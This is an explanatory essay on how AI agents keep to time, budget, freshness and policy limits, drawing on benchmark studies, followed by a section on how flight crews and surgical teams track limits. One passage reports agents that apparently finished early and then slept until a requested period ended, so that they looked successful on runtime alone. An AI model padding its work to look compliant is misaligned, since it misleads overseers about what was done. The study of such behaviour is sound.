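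The countdown did not help every model either. Sehgal and colleagues compared ten configurations of seven models, and only five showed a significant improvement after correction for multiple comparisons. Two of those five rose from zero to less than 4%. Qwen3-8B with reasoning turned off closed about 31% of its deals with or without the countdown. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning turned off closed none in either condition. This result can't be used to judge whether it can track time, because it could not have done worse without the countdown. GPT-5 spent so long reasoning that its negotiations averaged only about 2.5 messages.

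The evidence supports only a narrower version of the simple explanation. Showing the time left helped several models, and repeating the deadline does not account for the benefit. For GPT-4.1, the countdown worked better than both the reminder and the tracking instruction, as one would expect if the model didn't know how much time was left. However, Sehgal and colleagues report the urgency cue only for GPT-5.1-chat-latest. For that model, not knowing the time left was at most part of the problem.

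### Agents that can look at a clock

Sehgal and colleagues' agents could not check the time, but Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, tested newer agents that could call a tool to read the clock. They took 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, including science questions, programming, office work and automated research, and added an instruction to work on the task "for a full" period, such as 20 minutes. Each agent attempted each task with three different periods, each typically four times as long as the last. The periods ranged from about a minute to 60 hours. A timer that the agents could not see or change measured how long they took.

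| | Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | GPT-6 Astra in Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs within 5% of the requested time | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Runs that ended earlier | 55% | 13% | 3% |
| Runs that ended later | 41% | 48% | 34% |
| Typical factor by which a run missed the request | 2.86 | 1.77 | 1.18 |
| Increase in running time when the request grew 16-fold | 1.9-fold | 5.0-fold | 12.1-fold |

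Access to a clock was not enough to keep the agents to the requested time. Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, mostly worked for as long as the task needed, regardless of how long it was asked to work. It ran long on 79% of the shortest requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest. The requested time affected it much more on open-ended work, such as optimising a program, where there was always something left to improve. When Astra and Sol, both OpenAI models, missed the requested time, they mainly ran over, and most of Astra's overruns were small.

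Part of Fable's difficulty was that it checked the clock too late. On one chemistry question with a 75-second limit, it reasoned for ten minutes before first checking the clock "so I can pace this against the 1.25-minute window". It answered at 15 minutes. The clock was accurate, but Fable saw the time only when it asked for it. Because every agent had a clock, the experiment does not show how much worse they would have done without one, or whether sending them the time automatically would have helped.

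Fable and Astra ran in different harnesses, the software around the model, which could have caused the gap between them. To check, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code on 34 of the tasks and compared 98 runs of each model in each harness. Fable ended 5 of the 98 runs on time in Claude Code and 1 in Codex. Astra ended 60 on time in Codex and 26 in Claude Code. In both harnesses, Astra adjusted its running time to the request far more closely than Fable did, so most of the gap came from the model. The harness also had an effect, though some of Astra's drop in Claude Code may be due to the outside service used for the swapped runs. When the researchers repeated 20 of Astra's Codex runs through that service, the number on time fell from 12 to 7.

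Agents that ended on time had not always worked for the whole period. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the transcripts of 49 on-time Astra runs on tasks that involved tools. In 11 of them, the agent was still improving its result near the end or waiting for a job that the task needed. In 24 it was rechecking earlier work, and in 14 it appeared to have finished and then slept until the time was up. Sol did the same in 3 of 13 such runs, while all 4 of Fable's were still working. Anyone who checked only the running time would have counted the sleeping agents as successes, so the test should also measure whether the agent achieved the rule's purpose. For example, a shop that limits cases to ten minutes should also check how many customers got a correct answer.

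AgentTime tells agents to work for a full period rather than setting a maximum. An agent that runs a minute over would break a ten-minute cap, but it has arguably followed an instruction to work for "a full ten minutes". The late runs in the table therefore don't show how often agents would break a time cap. The figures also come from a single wording of the instruction and one run per task and period.

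### Clues hidden in the transcript

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also asked agents how long their finished runs had taken. They used 23 tasks that the agents had done with no requested duration, and gradually removed information about time. The answers were almost exact when a tool reported elapsed time, and still good when the agents had no tools and only the session transcript. When the researchers removed timestamps and other time cues, Sol's typical error grew fivefold, from a factor of 1.07 to 5.38. The errors of Fable and Astra reached factors of about 2.6, which was 1.9 times Fable's earlier error and 2.5 times Astra's.

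These agents had been reading the time from dates in file listings, test durations and timestamps in build logs, none of which anyone had provided as a clock. The stripped transcripts also lacked the models' own reasoning, so the missing time cues may not account for all of the increase. Most of Sol's and Astra's error came from short science questions. Without those, the typical factors were 1.7 for Sol, 1.4 for Astra and 2.0 for Fable.

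A test of how an agent does without a reading, such as the time, is valid only if the tester also removes any accidental sources of that reading. If the shop's order lookup returns the time of each query, for example, its agent can tell the time from the results. It may lose that ability if a programmer removes the timestamps while tidying up the lookup.

Agents are much worse at predicting how long they will take. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, found that models from four families overestimated the duration of their own tasks by a factor of four to seven, often predicting minutes for work that took seconds. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's agents also overestimated the duration of most tasks, though by smaller factors. Even Astra, which usually kept close to a requested period, was typically off by a factor of 2.9 when forecasting how long a task would take. An agent's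 own estimate is a poor basis for deciding whether it has time for one more step.

### Information that has gone stale

Time also matters because facts change after an agent has read them. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) presents TicToc, a dataset for studying whether agents know when to check again. It contains 1,864 conversations in 76 settings, from astronomical facts to restaurant waiting times. In each, the agent has already looked something up, and the user then asks a question that the earlier result would answer if it were still true. Each conversation has three versions, which differ only in how much time passes before that last question. For a fast-changing fact, the gap might be about three seconds, three minutes or three hours.

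At least five people judged whether the agent should answer directly or call the tool again. Cheng and colleagues kept the 3,016 cases with clear agreement and tested 18 models on them, with and without timestamps on the messages. Their score is the average of how often a model called the tool again when people thought it should and how often it answered directly when people thought another call was unnecessary. Guessing scores 50%.

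The best model scored just above 55% without timestamps, and no model exceeded 65% with them. Adding timestamps made most models call tools more often, whether or not anything was likely to have changed. A test therefore needs both cases where the agent should check again and cases where it shouldn't. A shop that tested only with stale readings would see more checks and wrongly conclude that its agent had learned to notice the time.

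Cheng and colleagues tested whether the models did better when the software stated the elapsed time, so that they didn't have to subtract one timestamp from another. Most did no better and a few gained up to four percentage points, so subtraction was not the difficulty. A general reminder that the environment might change and that the agent should be aware of the time had little or no effect. More detailed instructions, with examples of when to check again, substantially helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini but did little for most of the others.

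The models may instead have been using the number of turns as a rough sign of how much time had passed. They called tools more often in longer conversations, even when Cheng and colleagues compared conversations with similar time gaps. Fewer than 4% of the written reasoning traces from six Qwen3 models contained a timestamp. The timestamps were in the context, but the models rarely used them in their decisions. The models in this study are from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better. The smaller models that Cheng and colleagues retrained on such cases scored higher than before.

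### Conditions other than time

The same test works for facts unrelated to time. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, gave five models office tasks in which the deciding fact was hidden. In one, a user asks the agent to share a folder with a new engineer. The folder holds three files with harmless names, but one contains pay information that only the personnel department and managers may see. Nothing the agent receives reveals this, and it shares all three files.

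Each model faced 60 cases in which the requested action would break a company policy and 60 similar cases in which it would not. The models broke the policy in 54 to 59 of the 60 risky cases. Wu and Gong then added the company's general rules to the instructions but still withheld the facts about particular files and people. Violations fell from 95.3% of the risky cases to 40.7%, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 still broke the policy in 25% of them and GPT-5.4 nano in 85%.

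The original agents therefore lacked both the rules and the facts, and supplying the rules alone removed more than half of the violations. That does not contradict the Knowledge of Preconditions theorem, because an agent that knows a rule exists can decline or ask when it is unsure. Wu and Gong's count of errors in the safe cases covers violations, so it does not measure how often this caution led to over-refusal. Their comparison also does not include a model given both the rules and the facts, which would show how many of the remaining violations were due to missing facts. The original instructions, which told the agent to be proactive and avoid unnecessary questions, probably added to the violations too.

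*Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) gives a cleaner example of a reminder with no new information. In its puzzles, an agent may read records and then travel back in time once to change something, but not anything a record has already shown it. In one puzzle, a dance troupe needs a dragon head that someone may have left behind. If the agent first looks at a photo showing the head still in the hall, it can no longer go back and load the head onto the van. Looking at the photo cuts the chance of success from 100% to 30%.

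The instructions contain everything an agent needs to avoid these traps, but most models often read the harmful record. The table shows how often three models did this with the rule alone and with two kinds of note attached to every record. The general note states only that reading the record can make some changes impossible. The specific note names what reading that record would lock.

| Model | Rule alone | General note on every record | Specific note on every record |
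|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 28% | 3% | 4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 39% | 6% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 1% | 0% |

The general note worked as well as the specific one, even though it doesn't hint at which record is harmful. So these models could work out the consequences of reading a record, but often didn't without a reminder. Stating the same reminder once, in the rule, prevented only a third to a half of the harmful reads. Zhang suggests, but did not test, that a warning in each tool's description may work better than one in the general instructions. In the shop example, the 30-day rule would go in the refund tool's description. No reminder helped GPT-4o-mini, an older model, which read the harmful record in 72% of cases with the rule alone and 81% with the specific notes.

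### Limits the agent can count

A countable limit is useful in a test and sometimes as a permanent replacement for a vague one. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) reports on an agent that guided people through reflective exercises. The agent wrote 3.8 sentences per turn when told to "avoid long responses" and 2.3 when given an explicit cap of two sentences. Each instruction was used with a different group of participants, so the wording may not explain the whole difference. Instructions about manner had much less effect. The agent was supposed to ask gently challenging questions but challenged people in only 1.2% of its turns.

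*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) found that models can keep an exact count internally only up to a fairly low number. That number has barely changed from one generation to the next, and reasoning does not raise it for the typical model. The test is artificial, and agents can write down a running count, but an agent that keeps to a limit of eight messages may still lose track of a limit of 200 tool calls. If it does, the harness can keep the count, as in *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026), where the software tracks how many actions an agent has taken and how many edits it has made since it last saved.

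### From results to remedies

A test result applies to the model and harness that produced it. *ContractBench* (2026) measures whether agents respect the conditions attached to tool results, such as an expiry time, and uses a simulated clock to avoid waiting in real time. Across successive versions of GPT, the success rate rose from 23% to 71%, fell to 49%, then rose to 75%. The shop should therefore repeat its tests whenever it changes the model or what its tools return.

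The remedy also depends on whether the model or a program will act on the reading. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) concludes that displayed information helps "only as far as the model heeds it", while a program that enforces a rule is only as good as the information it has. The table lists common patterns of results, each with a likely cause and a first remedy. Each cause is a hypothesis to check by applying the remedy and running the test again.

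| Pattern of results | Likely cause | Remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
| The reading helps, but a reminder and an urgency cue do not | The agent lacked the reading | Push the reading into the context before each relevant action |
| A reminder helps as much as the reading | The agent had the information but did not apply the rule | Put the reminder where the agent acts, such as in the tool's description |
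| An urgency cue helps as much as the reading | The agent needed a push to act sooner, whatever the time | State what to do as the limit approaches, and check that the agent does not rush when it has time |
| An instruction to work out the condition helps as much as the reading | The facts were in the context, but the agent did not combine them | Have the harness do the calculation and show the result |
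| The agent keeps to a countable limit but not to the original one | It can plan around a limit but does not track this quantity | Restate the limit in countable units, or have the harness keep track |
| The agent can pull the reading but does so late or never | It does not recognise when it needs the reading | Push the reading, or have a gate check it |
| The reading changes behaviour equally in allowed and forbidden cases | The agent reacts to the presence of the reading and not to its value | Give explicit thresholds with examples, or have a program make the comparison |
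| The agent has the rule and the reading and still breaks the rule | It misjudges the case or gives another goal priority | Use a gate if a program can read the condition, or try another model |
| The agent fails every version, including the countable limit | It cannot do the task, or the test is too hard | Make the task easier and test again before adding a sensor |
| The agent succeeds without the reading | It already tracks the condition, perhaps from accidental clues | Find the clues and make sure that later changes do not remove them |

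## How flight crews and surgical teams keep track of limits

Several of these remedies move part of the monitoring out of the model, for example by having the harness do a calculation and show the result. Airlines and hospitals have long divided work between people and instruments in similar ways, and researchers have sat in cockpits and operating rooms to record how teams do it. Much of this research is ethnography, in which researchers watch people at work, interview them and read the documents they use. It gives detailed evidence about who or what can monitor a limit, and what goes wrong with each arrangement.

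### A speed limit that changes during the flight

An airliner's wings are shaped for fast flight and don't produce enough lift at low speed, so before landing the crew extends slats from the front edge and flaps from the back edge. These enlarge the wings and increase their lift. Each slat and flap setting has a minimum manoeuvring speed, which leaves a safety margin above the speed at which the wing stalls. A stall is a sudden loss of lift that always makes the aircraft lose height, so it is most dangerous near the ground. The rule is to fly no slower than the minimum for the current setting. Hutchins described how crews of the McDonnell Douglas MD-80, a mid-sized jet, follow this rule as they come in to land.

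The minimum speed depends on the aircraft's weight as well as the positions of its slats and flaps. For an MD-80 weighing 122,000 pounds, it is 227 knots (nautical miles per hour) with slats and flaps retracted, 177 with only the slats extended, 152 with the flaps at 15 degrees and 137 with the flaps at 40. A heavier aircraft has higher minimums. Because weight differs between flights and falls as the engines burn fuel, pilots cannot rely on one set of numbers.

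Extending all the slats and flaps early would keep the aircraft well above its minimum speeds, but airlines rule this out because fast air puts heavy loads on them. Under one operations manual, crews extend them near the minimum speed. Crews therefore have to match the slat and flap settings to the speed fairly closely, several times, while their workload is rising.

### From the weight figure to the needle

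The crew begins this work 25 to 30 minutes before landing, when it has relatively little else to do. One pilot flies the aircraft while the other handles the radio, systems and checklists and looks up the speeds. The second pilot starts with the aircraft's weight, which a display on the centre panel computes continuously. In Hutchins's example, it shows 121,600 pounds.

The second pilot then takes a booklet with a card for every 2,000 pounds or so, opens it at the card for 122,000 pounds and puts it where both pilots can see it. The card shows the weight and the speeds that go with it, so a pilot who picks the right weight gets the right speeds without calculating anything. The open booklet also shows which weight the crew chose.

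Next, the second pilot reads the speeds aloud and the flying pilot repeats them. Each pilot has an airspeed dial with a needle and small sliding markers, called bugs, around the rim. Both pilots slide their four black bugs to 227, 177, 152 and 128 knots. The first three are minimum speeds, and 128 is the landing speed with the flaps at 40 degrees. An orange marker inside the instrument, the "salmon bug", shows the target speed set for the automatic flight systems.

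Ten to fifteen minutes later the aircraft begins to slow, and the needle moves round the dial towards the first bug. As it gets close, the flying pilot calls for the next wing setting. The second pilot can check the speed on the other dial before moving the lever. At some airlines, both pilots must also see from an indicator light that the slats have come out before they let the speed fall below the first bug.

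On the final approach, the second pilot reads out the checklist item "Flight instruments and bugs". Each pilot compares the bugs on their own dial with those on the other dial and with the card, and confirms aloud that they match. At 500 feet above the airfield, the second pilot calls out something like "Five hundred feet, plus four, seven down", which means the aircraft is four knots faster than its target and descending at 700 feet per minute. With the flaps in their landing position, the second pilot also speaks up whenever the speed is more than five knots off target.

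By this point the crew has had the limit in several forms, which differ in how long they last and who can use them.

| Form | How long it lasts | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Weight display | Changes as the engines burn fuel | Determines which card applies, and allows a later check of that choice |
| Open speed card | The whole approach | Gives both pilots the speeds and the weight behind them |
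| Spoken speeds | Only while someone is speaking | Start the setting of the bugs and let each pilot check what the other heard |
| Bugs on two dials | Until someone moves them | Put the limit beside the present speed |
| Callouts | Only while someone is speaking | Give the speed to a pilot whose eyes are on the runway |

### What the markers change

Without bugs, a pilot who is slowing down has to remember that the next limit is 177 knots, read the present speed from a scale on which some marks have no number, and compare the two. Bugs let the pilot just look at how close the needle is to a marker. Hutchins objects to calling the bug a memory aid because the pilot's memory is no better than before, and the pilot is doing a different and easier task. The cockpit, as a system of people and instruments, is now better able to retain the speeds and use them at the right moment.

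The pilot still has to remember which wing setting belongs to each bug, because the dial doesn't label them. In effect, the pilot sees the dial as a row of zones. When the needle is between 227 and 177, for example, the slats should be out.

The salmon bug simplifies the callouts in a way its designers did not plan. Its base covers about ten knots on the scale, so the second pilot can tell whether the speed is within five knots of the target by checking whether the needle points at the base. An engineer who wrote the specifications for the airspeed indicator in the Boeing 757 and 767 told Hutchins that the specifications did not state the base's width. The engineers had drawn it wide enough to find easily and narrow enough to cover only one large mark at a time.

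The bugs also let the crew look up the speeds before the busy part of the approach. A radio call in the meantime can make a pilot forget a number, but it won't move a bug. The drawback is that the crew must rely on a forecast, since it chooses the card for the plane's expected landing weight.

Over six years, Hutchins made more than 100 flights as an observer in airline cockpits. He also studied recordings of crews in simulators, interviewed pilots and held a commercial pilot's certificate. He calls his account of the approach "somewhat stylized" because it is a composite based on an airline's manual, not a record of one flight. He never saw a crew fail to work out and set its approach speeds, but crews that failed 3% of the time would still complete 100 flights without a failure about once in 20 tries. The crews also knew that a researcher was sitting behind them. His study is strong evidence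 of how crews do the task, but his claim that the bugs make it easier rests on an analysis of what the task requires. He did not time pilots or count their errors with and without bugs.

### When all the copies agree and all are wrong

Pilots can make small mistakes when they copy speeds from a card to a dial. According to Hutchins, the most common is probably swapping two digits. If one pilot sets 172 instead of 127, the other dial and the card still show 127, so the pilots have a good chance of catching the mistake when they cross-check.

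A wrong card is much harder to notice. Suppose the second pilot opens the booklet at 112,000 pounds instead of 122,000. Minimum speeds rise roughly with the square root of weight, so the first limit on that card would be about 217 knots instead of 227, and the landing speed about 123 instead of 128. Both pilots would set their bugs to these speeds, compare dials and correctly report that everything matched. The second pilot would later compare the needle with a marker five knots too low and find the speed on target. The dial settings, spoken numbers and callouts all come from the card, so the pilots cannot detect the error by checking them against each other.

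The crew can catch this error only by rechecking the weight. Hutchins points out that the card usually stands a few inches below the weight display, where a pilot can easily compare the two figures. However, the required cross-check of the bugs does not include this comparison. If the weight display is wrong, the two figures will still match.

Such errors have happened at take-off, where crews also need speeds that depend on weight. In *How a cockpit calculates its speeds*, Henriqson, van Winsen and colleagues (2011) examined how these speeds are calculated in a modern airliner and asked why crews so rarely notice mistakes. They analysed documents, observed flights, interviewed people and studied 22 events in which the calculation had gone wrong. Like Hutchins, they treated the crew and its equipment as one system, and emphasised the human contribution less than accident investigators usually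 do. This shifts attention from the person who made the slip to how the wrong figure reached the runway.

The 22 events do not show how often crews miscalculate. Estimating that would also require a count of the take-offs on which crews made a mistake and caught it, and an error corrected at the gate seldom leads to an investigation. The events do show that the many overlapping copies Hutchins describes are no guarantee against error, because the copies can all come from one source.

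### A correct reading that the engineer rejected

A second source does not help if people decide to disbelieve it. Hazlehurst (2003), in *The Cockpit as Multiple Activity System*, quotes an account of a simulated flight in which a crew had to release fuel to become light enough to land. The captain and first officer correctly settled on a landing weight of 570,000 pounds. The flight engineer then calculated that releasing enough fuel would take four and a half minutes, about a third of the time it required. The captain accepted the figure without comment. The engineer stopped releasing fuel after three minutes, was unsatisfied and began to recalculate, but a hydraulic failure planned by the experimenters interrupted him.

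Over the next eight very busy minutes, the engineer noticed that the weight was much too high and decided to deal with it, but he was interrupted again before he could. The captain then saw that the weight indicator read 647,000 pounds and decided to land overweight. A minute and a half later, the engineer reached the fuel item on the landing checklist. He spent another minute and a half rechecking his calculations, then said the weight computer must be wrong. The simulator landed at 172 knots and 77,000 pounds too heavy, exactly the difference between the indicator's reading and the target.

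The mistake began as a wrong calculation that a colleague accepted without repeating it. The weight indicator did not depend on that calculation, so it provided an independent check, which a crew with a wrong speed card lacks. But when the indicator and the calculation disagreed, the engineer had no agreed way to decide between them, and rechecking his own arithmetic could not show whether the indicator was right. Comparing the figures with the fuel remaining in the tanks, or having someone else do a second calculation, might have shown which was right.

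Hazlehurst takes the story from a 1984 article by John Lauber, who later served on the US National Transportation Safety Board. The story most likely comes from *A simulator study of the interaction of pilot workload with errors* (Smith, 1979), a NASA experiment in which airline crews flew a complete simulated flight at one of two levels of workload. Crews varied greatly in how many errors they made, but those with the heavier workload made more on average. The increase was unrelated to the rise in the crews' heart rates, though it was associated with the number of days since their last flight. The engineer's case is one striking example from a group of crews that differed widely, so it does not show how often crews reject a correct reading.

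### Movements that run on their own

Roth, Mavin and Munro (2015) make the sharpest criticism of Hutchins in *How a cockpit forgets speeds (and speed-related events)*. They argue that Hutchins and Henriqson and colleagues all fall short because so much of flying consists of trained movement. An experienced pilot reaches, looks and sets controls in a fixed order and rhythm, with each action prompting the next. Roth, Mavin and Munro call such a series a flow, or a "kinetic melody".

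Roth, Mavin and Munro drew on pilots who thought aloud, discussed their performance after the simulator tests they must pass twice a year, and explained their actions while watching recordings of their own simulator flights. The flows, or series of movements that belong to a particular cockpit, showed up most clearly in pilots who flew more than one type of aircraft, because one cockpit could set off the movements that belonged to another. The researchers use these flows to explain how crews forget speeds or fail to calculate them.

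A bug helps only if the pilot sets it and then looks at it, as trained routine requires. A pilot who slips into the routine for another aircraft may skip setting the bug while the rest of the approach feels normal. Hutchins discusses what pilots must know and remember, but mostly as information that passes from one form to another, which makes it easy to overlook a step that never starts. The evidence also has a weakness, because pilots carry out practised movements with little attention and so may not reliably report what triggered them, even with a recording in front of them.

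### A checklist that survived an interruption

Airlines use checklists partly to catch missed steps in a routine. Hazlehurst studied one checklist in detail from a video of a practising airline crew in a Boeing 727 simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. The crew was preparing to fly from Sacramento to Los Angeles. The 727 has a captain, a first officer and a second officer, or flight engineer, who sits behind the other two. Hazlehurst transcribed a little over two minutes, in which the crew taxied towards the runway and ran through the Before Takeoff checklist.

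The checklist repeats work the crew has already done. The pilots first set the flaps, speeds and other controls on their own. The second officer then reads out each item, and one or both pilots check it and answer. When the second officer called "Flaps", for example, the first officer touched the card with the take-off figures, pointed to the flap indicator and answered that both showed 15 degrees.

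Soon afterwards, the captain lost his bearings and asked whether they had reached the taxiway, just as the second officer was calling for the compass indicators. The first officer told the captain to keep going, then tried to resume the checklist by giving his own answer about the compass, but a radio message from the ground controller interrupted him. Once the captain had found the way, the second officer repeated the compass item, 13 seconds after he had first called it. Both pilots answered, and the crew completed this part of the list.

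Hazlehurst attributes the recovery to how the crew divided the work. The second officer was responsible for keeping their place in the list, so the pilots could deal with the taxiway and the radio without remembering where they had stopped. He only had to keep a finger on the next item, and he could see from the pilots' behaviour when they were free again. The pilots also had copies of the list in front of them and expected it to resume. Lauber had proposed restarting a checklist from the top after any interruption, but Hazlehurst considers this unworkable because almost everything that happens in a cockpit interrupts something.

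The transcript also contains a small lapse of the kind that interests Roth, Mavin and Munro. After the flaps, the first officer's hand went straight to the next control, the speed brake, ten seconds before he answered for it. The second officer is supposed to verify each item himself, but he probably cannot see every control from his seat and often relies on watching the pilot's hand. Here the hand had already moved away when he called the item. The lapse did no harm, but it left the first officer checking the item almost alone.

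The arrangement also depends on the second officer having attention to spare. Later in the same flight, a generator failed, and he was so busy calculating figures for the landing that he coordinated poorly with the captain on the emergency procedure. Hazlehurst's evidence is about two minutes of transcript from one crew, which is enough to show that a crew can recover this way, but not how often it works or whether crews of two do as well.

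Two accidents show what can happen when nobody has the job of watching a limit. In 1972 the crew of a Lockheed L-1011 became absorbed in a faulty landing gear light while the aircraft slowly descended into the Florida Everglades. In 1978 a DC-8 ran out of fuel a few miles from Portland airport while its crew tried to resolve a landing gear problem. Both cockpits had instruments for the quantity that mattered, height in the first case and fuel in the second. A callout, such as one at 500 feet, forces somebody to read the instrument at a fixed point, whatever else is going on.

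### Limits kept by talking

Surgeons have even less chance than pilots to look at instruments. In many open-heart operations, the team stops the heart with a solution called cardioplegia, which also protects the muscle while it is without its normal blood supply. The protection wears off, so the team has to track the time since the last dose and how well the heart is responding. The surgeon can see the heart, while the perfusionist, who runs the heart-lung machine, has the timers, pressures and volumes. The team needs information from both of them to decide when to give the next dose.

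Ethnographers who studied this coordination sorted what the surgeon and perfusionist said to each other into six types of exchange. Some made the present situation clear to both. Others set out goals and what was likely to happen next, so that the other person could prepare. The rest shared new knowledge, as when one of them explained a discovery about the case. When a perfusionist announces that 20 minutes have passed since the last dose, the surgeon gets the reading without looking up, much as a pilot does from the second pilot's callout. If the surgeon replies that one more stitch will take two minutes, the perfusionist learns something that no instrument on the machine could show.

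In ten consecutive heart operations on children, observers counted 10,167 communications, or about 1,000 per operation. Those between the main surgeon and the perfusionist made up 12.4%, or nearly one a minute. Most of them presumably had nothing to do with limits, and a team that talks more is not necessarily safer.

Surgical teams also leave some information unsaid. Practitioners of coronary bypass surgery agreed on 64 items that a team must say aloud for an operation to be safe, and researchers then looked for these items in six recorded operations. On average, each item came up in 4.4 of the six. The team may have known an unspoken item anyway, because someone could see it or it had not changed. But the others can't tell from silence alone why an item went unmentioned, just as the refund agent couldn't interpret silence from the fraud service. If the perfusionist does not mention the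 time since the last dose, either the next dose is not yet due or the perfusionist has forgotten. The teams did guard against mishearing by using call-backs, in which the listener responds so that the speaker knows the message has arrived, much as the flying pilot repeats the speeds. Call-backs made up much of the talk at critical moments. However, team members rarely addressed a colleague by name, which can leave it unclear who should answer in a crowded room.

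### Four recurring properties

The cockpit and the operating room differ in most respects, but the same four properties turn up in both:

1. **The marker sits where someone decides to act.** The bug is on the dial that the pilot watches while slowing down, and the perfusionist's words reach a surgeon who is looking at the heart. A limit in a manual, or on a panel that nobody is facing, would be equally accurate and much less useful.
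2. **Comparison replaces recall.** The pilot compares a needle with a marker, and the second officer finds his place from a finger on a list. Somebody still has to know what the marker means.
3. **Two people hold the value independently.** Each pilot has a dial with its own bugs, and each can catch the other's slips. In surgery, the two people mostly hold different facts and have to combine them.
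4. **One wrong input spreads to every copy.** A wrong speed card leads to wrong bugs, wrong callouts and a cross-check that finds nothing amiss.

The protection two people provide depends on where their copies of a limit come from. Suppose, for illustration, that each pilot independently sets a particular bug wrongly on one approach in 100. Both bugs will be wrong on one approach in 10,000, and even then they will rarely be wrong by the same amount, so comparing the dials catches nearly every slip. Now suppose that the second pilot also picks the wrong card on one approach in 1,000. Both pilots set their bugs from that card, so the bugs will be wrong but will match. Comparing the dials can't catch this mistake, so it becomes the main danger even though it is rarer.

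An independent check, such as having each pilot read the weight and choose a speed card separately, could catch a wrong card, but adding a third pilot with a third dial would not help, because that dial would be set from the same card. Similarly, if a model and a gate in an agent's harness both rely on one order lookup, they will make the same mistake when the lookup returns a wrong date. Sometimes the easiest protection is to show the source beside the result, as the speed card does by listing the weight it applies to, so that anyone who doubts the result can check where it came from.

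### What watching cannot settle

This doesn't prove that the four properties are why crews usually keep to their limits. Nearly every crew that Hutchins observed used the same procedures, so he had no similar crews without bugs or cross-checks to compare them with. Such crews would probably also have differed in aircraft, airline and training, any of which could have explained a difference in errors. In studies of failures, a feature found in every case may be just as common in flights that went well.

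Experiments can separate these influences. Hazlehurst reports one by Everett Palmer and Asaf Degani, who in 1991 compared paper checklists with electronic ones, including a version that sensed the aircraft's state automatically. When pilots ran a checklist alone, they did better with paper. With the electronic lists, they tended to accept what the computer indicated without looking at the controls. The difference disappeared when one crew member read the items and another answered. This supports the idea that involving a second person helps, and it suggests that an accurate reading can make people check less. The pilots in this experiment trusted an instrument too readily, whereas the engineer on the simulated flight distrusted one that was right, so encouraging crews to trust their instruments more, or less, would not have fixed both problems.

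The effect of a marker's position can be tested the same way. Pilots on a visual approach have to keep looking back and forth between the runway and the airspeed dial. In *Peripheral Airspeed Indication for Manual Approach*, Caron, van Paassen and colleagues (2025) installed an inexpensive light bar at the edge of the pilot's view in a full-motion simulator at Delft University of Technology. The bar shows how far the aircraft is from its approach speed, so a pilot can notice a deviation while looking at the runway. They examined how well pilots hold their speed and flight path. In a simulator, researchers can add or remove such a display while keeping the aircraft, weather and pilots the same, which an observer on a scheduled flight cannot do.

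## Showing the agent where it stands

A pilot can look at the speed bug on the dial at any moment, but a language model gets its readings as text in its context. A designer therefore has to decide how a reading gets there, what it contains, how often it appears, and what happens to it when the harness compacts a long conversation. Spending limits are a good test case because several research groups have shown agents their spending so far and measured the effect.

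### Pushed or pulled

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, built the Budget Tracker, which pushes a reading of the remaining budget to the agent. Their main agents answered hard questions by searching the web and opening pages, with a separate limit on each. After every tool result, the harness added a short block with the number of searches and pages used and remaining. The initial instructions also advised the agent how to behave at four levels of remaining budget. The comparison agents had the same tools and limits but received neither the counts nor the advice. The researchers later added the tracker to a customer-service agent for a simulated shop and to an agent that repairs software.

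| Task and model | Tool calls allowed | Solved without the tracker | Solved with the tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 per tool | 10.3% | 12.8% |
| Web questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 per tool | 12.6% | 14.6% |
| Retail customer service, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 in total | 47.8% | 55.5% |
| Retail customer service, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 in total | 59.0% | 63.2% |
| Software repair, Gemini 3 Flash | 50 in total | 36.8% | 55.4% |
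| Software repair, Gemini 3 Flash | 70 in total | 63.0% | 70.0% |

With 100 searches available, the agents without the tracker used about 14 on average, stopping because they concluded that they had an answer or were stuck. An agent with the tracker and a limit of ten did as well as one with no tracker and a limit of 100, and cost 31% less to run. The gains on web questions were small, between 1.0 and 2.6 points across three models and three sets of questions, and some were no larger than the variation between runs. The largest gain came in software repair under the tighter limit. Agents with and without the tracker made about 46 calls per task there, so the tracker improved results without adding calls.

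The tracker is also part of a larger system, BATS, which makes the agent plan around its remaining budget, check each answer and start again if budget is left. BATS raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the main set of web questions to 24.6%, but it used about 87 searches per question and cost roughly eleven times as much as the plain agent. A version that stopped at the first answer to pass its check scored 18.7%. Without the planning and checking, its score fell to 14.6%, the same as with the tracker alone, so most of the extra gain came from the other parts of BATS.

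The harness ended each run when an allowance ran out, so these scores show how much an agent achieves under a limit but not whether it would keep to the limit on its own. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) measured overspending in *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*. Each of their 765 tasks came with a budget of 50, which agents were able to exceed, and about 20 tools with random prices between 5 and 50 per call. One group of agents had no cost information. Another saw the prices and, after every call, the amount spent so far.

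GPT-4.1 mini exceeded the budget in 65.5% of tasks without cost information and 32.8% with it. For GPT-5 nano, the rate fell from 75.3% to 12.4%. Some of this improvement must come from knowing the prices at all, and the experiment doesn't separate that effect from the effect of seeing the running total. The display clearly helped, but GPT-4.1 mini still broke the rule in about a third of its tasks. A shop that looked only at its average spending, which was below the budget at 43.4, would have missed this.

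Some models rarely check a reading that they have to request. In *Timely Machine*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models a timer tool and three sets of maths and science questions. They had to answer in three quarters of the time each had taken without a limit. The instructions called time the model's "most critical resource", but GPT-5.1 called the timer on only 8% of the questions in two sets and 40% in the third. It finished between a third and a half of the questions in each set on time. DeepSeek-V3.2 called the timer on every question. It finished 75% of one set on time, against GPT-5.1's 34%, but did no better than GPT-5.1 on the other two.

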